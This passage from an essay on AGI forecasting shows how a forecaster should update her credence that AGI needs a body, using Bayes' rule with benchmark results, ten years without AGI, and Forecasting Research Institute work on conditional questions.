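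The effect on her credence is less clear. People who think AGI needs a body to understand causes, or to develop a child's common sense, had no particular reason to expect AI to fail at algebra, though those who think even abstract concepts depend on bodily experience had more reason to expect it. The forecaster might lower her credence from 20% to 18%.

Robot-learning results mainly affect the body-needed dates. If the 2026 success of Generalist AI's GEN-1 with very little robot data persuades the forecaster to cut her body-needed median from 20 years to 16, her combined median moves only from 9.5 years to 9.1, but the 90th percentile moves from 34 to 31. Her credence can stay at 20%, because faster learning by robots doesn't show whether general intelligence depends on it. (She might lower it slightly because GEN-1 learned so much from people, and her wording doesn't count recordings of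 people as a body.)

To update the credence itself, she needs a result that the two cases predict differently. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this than FrontierMath does. It is a set of unfamiliar video-game puzzles with no instructions, so players have to learn the rules by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all of them, and in March 2026 the best AI system scored 0.5%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its model Astra, gives a score of 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that score only with software that uses features OpenAI designed. With the foundation's standard software, Astra scored 62.7%. Even the lower score is a large improvement in learning by acting, from a system that probably never had a body. That would be surprising if only physical action could teach a system about causes. But acting in a game is much simpler than acting in a kitchen,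 and she would have to confirm that none of Astra's training came from physical machines.

### How far to move the credence

Suppose a forecaster's credence that AGI needs a body is 20%. She then makes an observation that had a 60% chance of happening if AGI doesn't need a body, and a 20% chance if it does. Out of 100 cases that match her initial beliefs, AGI doesn't need a body in 80, and the observation happens in 48 of those. AGI needs a body in the other 20, and the observation happens in 4 of those. The observation therefore happens in 52 cases, and AGI needs a body in 4 of them, so her credence should fall to 4/52, or about 8%.

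This is Bayes' rule, and it is simpler in odds:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | body needed) / P(observation | body not needed)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is one third, so her odds fall from 1:4 to 1:12, or a credence of 7.7%. Chances of 6% and 2% would give the same result, because only the ratio matters. If her dates for each case stay the same, the median falls from 9.5 years to 8.5 and the 90th percentile from 34 to 28. An observation three times as likely if AGI needs a body would raise her credence from 20% to 43%.

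The ratio is hard to choose because there are several reasons why AGI might need a body, and only some of them imply failure on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Suppose a third of her 20% rests on the argument from causes, and she thinks Astra's success was three times as likely if AGI needs no body as it was if that argument is right. The rest of her 20% rests on touch or on years of childlike experience, which have no bearing on video games. Averaged over all the reasons AGI might need a body, the success was 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1, or 7/9, as likely as it was if AGI needs no body. Her credence falls only to 16%, and the argument from causes now accounts for a smaller share of it.

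People who judge a ratio after the event tend to exaggerate it, because they remember the outcome as having been more predictable than it was, especially on their own view. Probabilities written down beforehand are a check on this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a tournament the Institute ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on various global risks. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

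Suppose an opponent of the necessity claim now says that the gold medal had a 60% chance if AGI needs no body and a 10% chance if it does. Those figures would lower a 20% credence in the claim to 4%. But someone who held that 20% credence and gave the medal an 8.6% chance overall cannot have believed the 60% figure, since it implies an overall chance of at least 48% (80% of 60%).

The recorded 8.6% still doesn't determine the ratio. Chances of 9% and 7% average to 8.6% at her weights, and so do chances of about 10.3% and 1.7%. The first pair would put her credence at 16%, and the second would put it at 4%. To avoid hindsight bias, the forecaster has to write down both conditional probabilities before she learns the result.

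She also has to account for which results get reported. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce AI's successes on open problems but not its failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of solving each open problem if AGI needs no body and a 2.5% chance if it does. On a single problem chosen in advance, a success would be twice as likely if AGI needs no body. But if a company tries 100 such problems and announces any success, the chance of at least one announcement is 99% if AGI needs no body and 92% if it does, so an announcement is almost no evidence. A fixed list of 68 problems is therefore more useful to her than press releases.

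### Ten years without AGI

Suppose ten years pass and AGI hasn't arrived. In the running example, the chance of that was 40% if AGI doesn't need a body and 78% if it does. The likelihood ratio is about 1.9, so her credence that AGI needs a body rises from 20% to 33%, although nobody has produced a new argument about bodies.

| Years without AGI | Chance of this if body not needed | Chance of this if body needed | Credence that AGI needs a body |
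|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 5 | 70% | 94% | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 78% | 33% |
| 20 | 15% | 50% | 45% |
| 50 | 2% | 15% | 65% |

A single uneventful year raises her credence only from 20% to 20.2%, because she hardly expected AGI within a year whether or not it needs a body.

This can look like a retreat, as if she were rescuing a failed forecast with an excuse she used to think unlikely. But she was committed to the change from the start. At the beginning she gives AGI a 52% chance of arriving within ten years. If it does, the early date alone should lower her credence to 8.4%. If it doesn't, her credence should rise to 32.6%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is

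0.52 × 8.4% + 0.48 × 32.6% = 20%

which is where she started. She can't plan to end up more confident in the claim, and if she raises her credence when AGI is late, she has to lower it when AGI is early. Leaving it at 20% after ten years would be the mistake, because it would mean ignoring that one case had predicted the delay better than the other.

Her dates also change. After ten years, her median is another nine years away. She has only removed the dates that passed and rescaled the rest. Her original forecast already gave a 24% chance to dates more than nineteen years away, so the later median doesn't mean she thinks AGI is always a decade off.

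Readers will see this more easily if the forecaster published the whole distribution. Ord warns in his Forethought essay that most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects such complaints in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when it was meant as an illustration. If she had published only "9.5 years", critics could fairly complain after ten. Changing her definition of AGI, or deciding that simulators had counted as bodies all along, would be a real retreat.

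The 33% depends on the gap between her two sets of dates. If her median for the case where AGI needs a body were 13 years instead of 20, ten years without AGI would raise her credence only to 28%. If both cases had the same dates, the wait would not change her credence.

The wait is also evidence that AGI takes longer than she thought even if it doesn't need a body. Suppose she had given equal odds to medians of 5, 8 and 12 years for that case. After ten years without AGI, the 12-year median would have a 48% chance of being right and the 5-year median only 18%. Her credence in the need for a body would still be about 33%, so the delay supports both explanations. Anyone who thinks AGI needs something else that is still missing, such as continuous learning, can raise their credence in that for the same reason.

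After five years her credence is 25%. If she waits five more and applies the full ten-year ratio of 1.9 to that 25%, she counts the first five years twice and gets 39%. The right ratio for the second five years is about 1.4, which takes her to 33%.

In practice, she would learn much more over ten years than just that AGI had not arrived. If robots had collected 100,000 years of data by then, and systems trained on all of it still fell well short of AGI, a lack of physical experience would no longer be a good explanation for the delay. Her credence should then rise much less than the table implies, or even fall.

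### Writing the questions in advance

Sarma and colleagues recommend that people who rely on AGI forecasts decide in advance which observable events will make them reconsider. Their examples include AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and AI that does more than half of AI research. Both mainly concern arrival dates that assume AGI doesn't need a body, so a forecaster who is unsure of that assumption needs other triggers too.

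| Event | Credence that AGI needs a body | Dates if not needed | Dates if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes software projects lasting weeks | Little change | Earlier | Somewhat earlier, if AI also speeds up robotics |
| Robot shipments stop doubling | No change | Little change | Later |
| Adding robot experience to a model's training clearly improves its desk work | Higher | Little change | Depends on how much experience it took |
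| AI that never learned with a physical machine does nearly all desk work | Zero | AGI has arrived | – |

Suppose she gives the robot-experience result a 50% chance by 2029 if AGI needs a body and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which makes the overall chance 18%. Her credence that AGI needs a body would rise from 20% to 56% if the result happens and fall to 12% if it doesn't. The answer would move her credence by about 13 points on average, so this is a good question to research. A question about robot shipments would not change this credence, however much it mattered for her AGI dates.

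The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such questions systematically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each, on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each person gave a probability, named earlier events that would change it, and estimated the new probability if each event happened. Together, these estimates form a conditional tree. The team turned the events into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much the answers would change their minds, taking into account how likely each answer was.

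Nine of 13 questions developed from interviews were more informative than all ten popular questions taken from forecasting platforms, mostly Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The outcome of a well-known bet about whether a machine will pass a Turing test would reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction by only about 0.3%, compared with about 6% for the best interview question, which was about AI causing large numbers of deaths without an adequate response.

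So even the best question leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved. Another of the Institute's projects had people who disagreed about AI risk spend eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and explain their disagreement. Answering one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between them. The experts and superforecasters in the study by McCaslin and colleagues also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Experts ranked a question about machines matching human intelligence by 2050 third out of 13, while superforecasters ranked it twelfth.

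Forecasters also make mistakes when asked for conditional probabilities. Some of the superforecasters at first gave numbers implying that extinction together with a warning event was more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. The forecaster can check for the same error in her own numbers. If her probability that AGI needs a body is 20%, her probability that it needs one *and* arrives after 2050 can't be higher than that.

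The larger problem is that nobody knows how accurate conditional forecasts are. McCaslin and colleagues found little experimental evidence on their accuracy, and most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) explains that people can score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs. Forecasters may never find out whether AGI needs a body, because an AGI that learned in robots would be consistent with either answer. They then couldn't be sure which set of dates to check.

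*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters predict each other's judgements. Those predictions can be scored immediately, without waiting to see when AGI arrives. This rewards careful reasoning, but forecasters who share a mistake about whether AGI needs a body would still score well.

The forecaster also can't just trust whoever has been right so far. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved, it found almost no correlation between how accurately people had answered them and what they believed about risks by 2100. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will test forecasts made eight years ahead, but in the running example half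 of the body-needed probability lies more than twenty years away.
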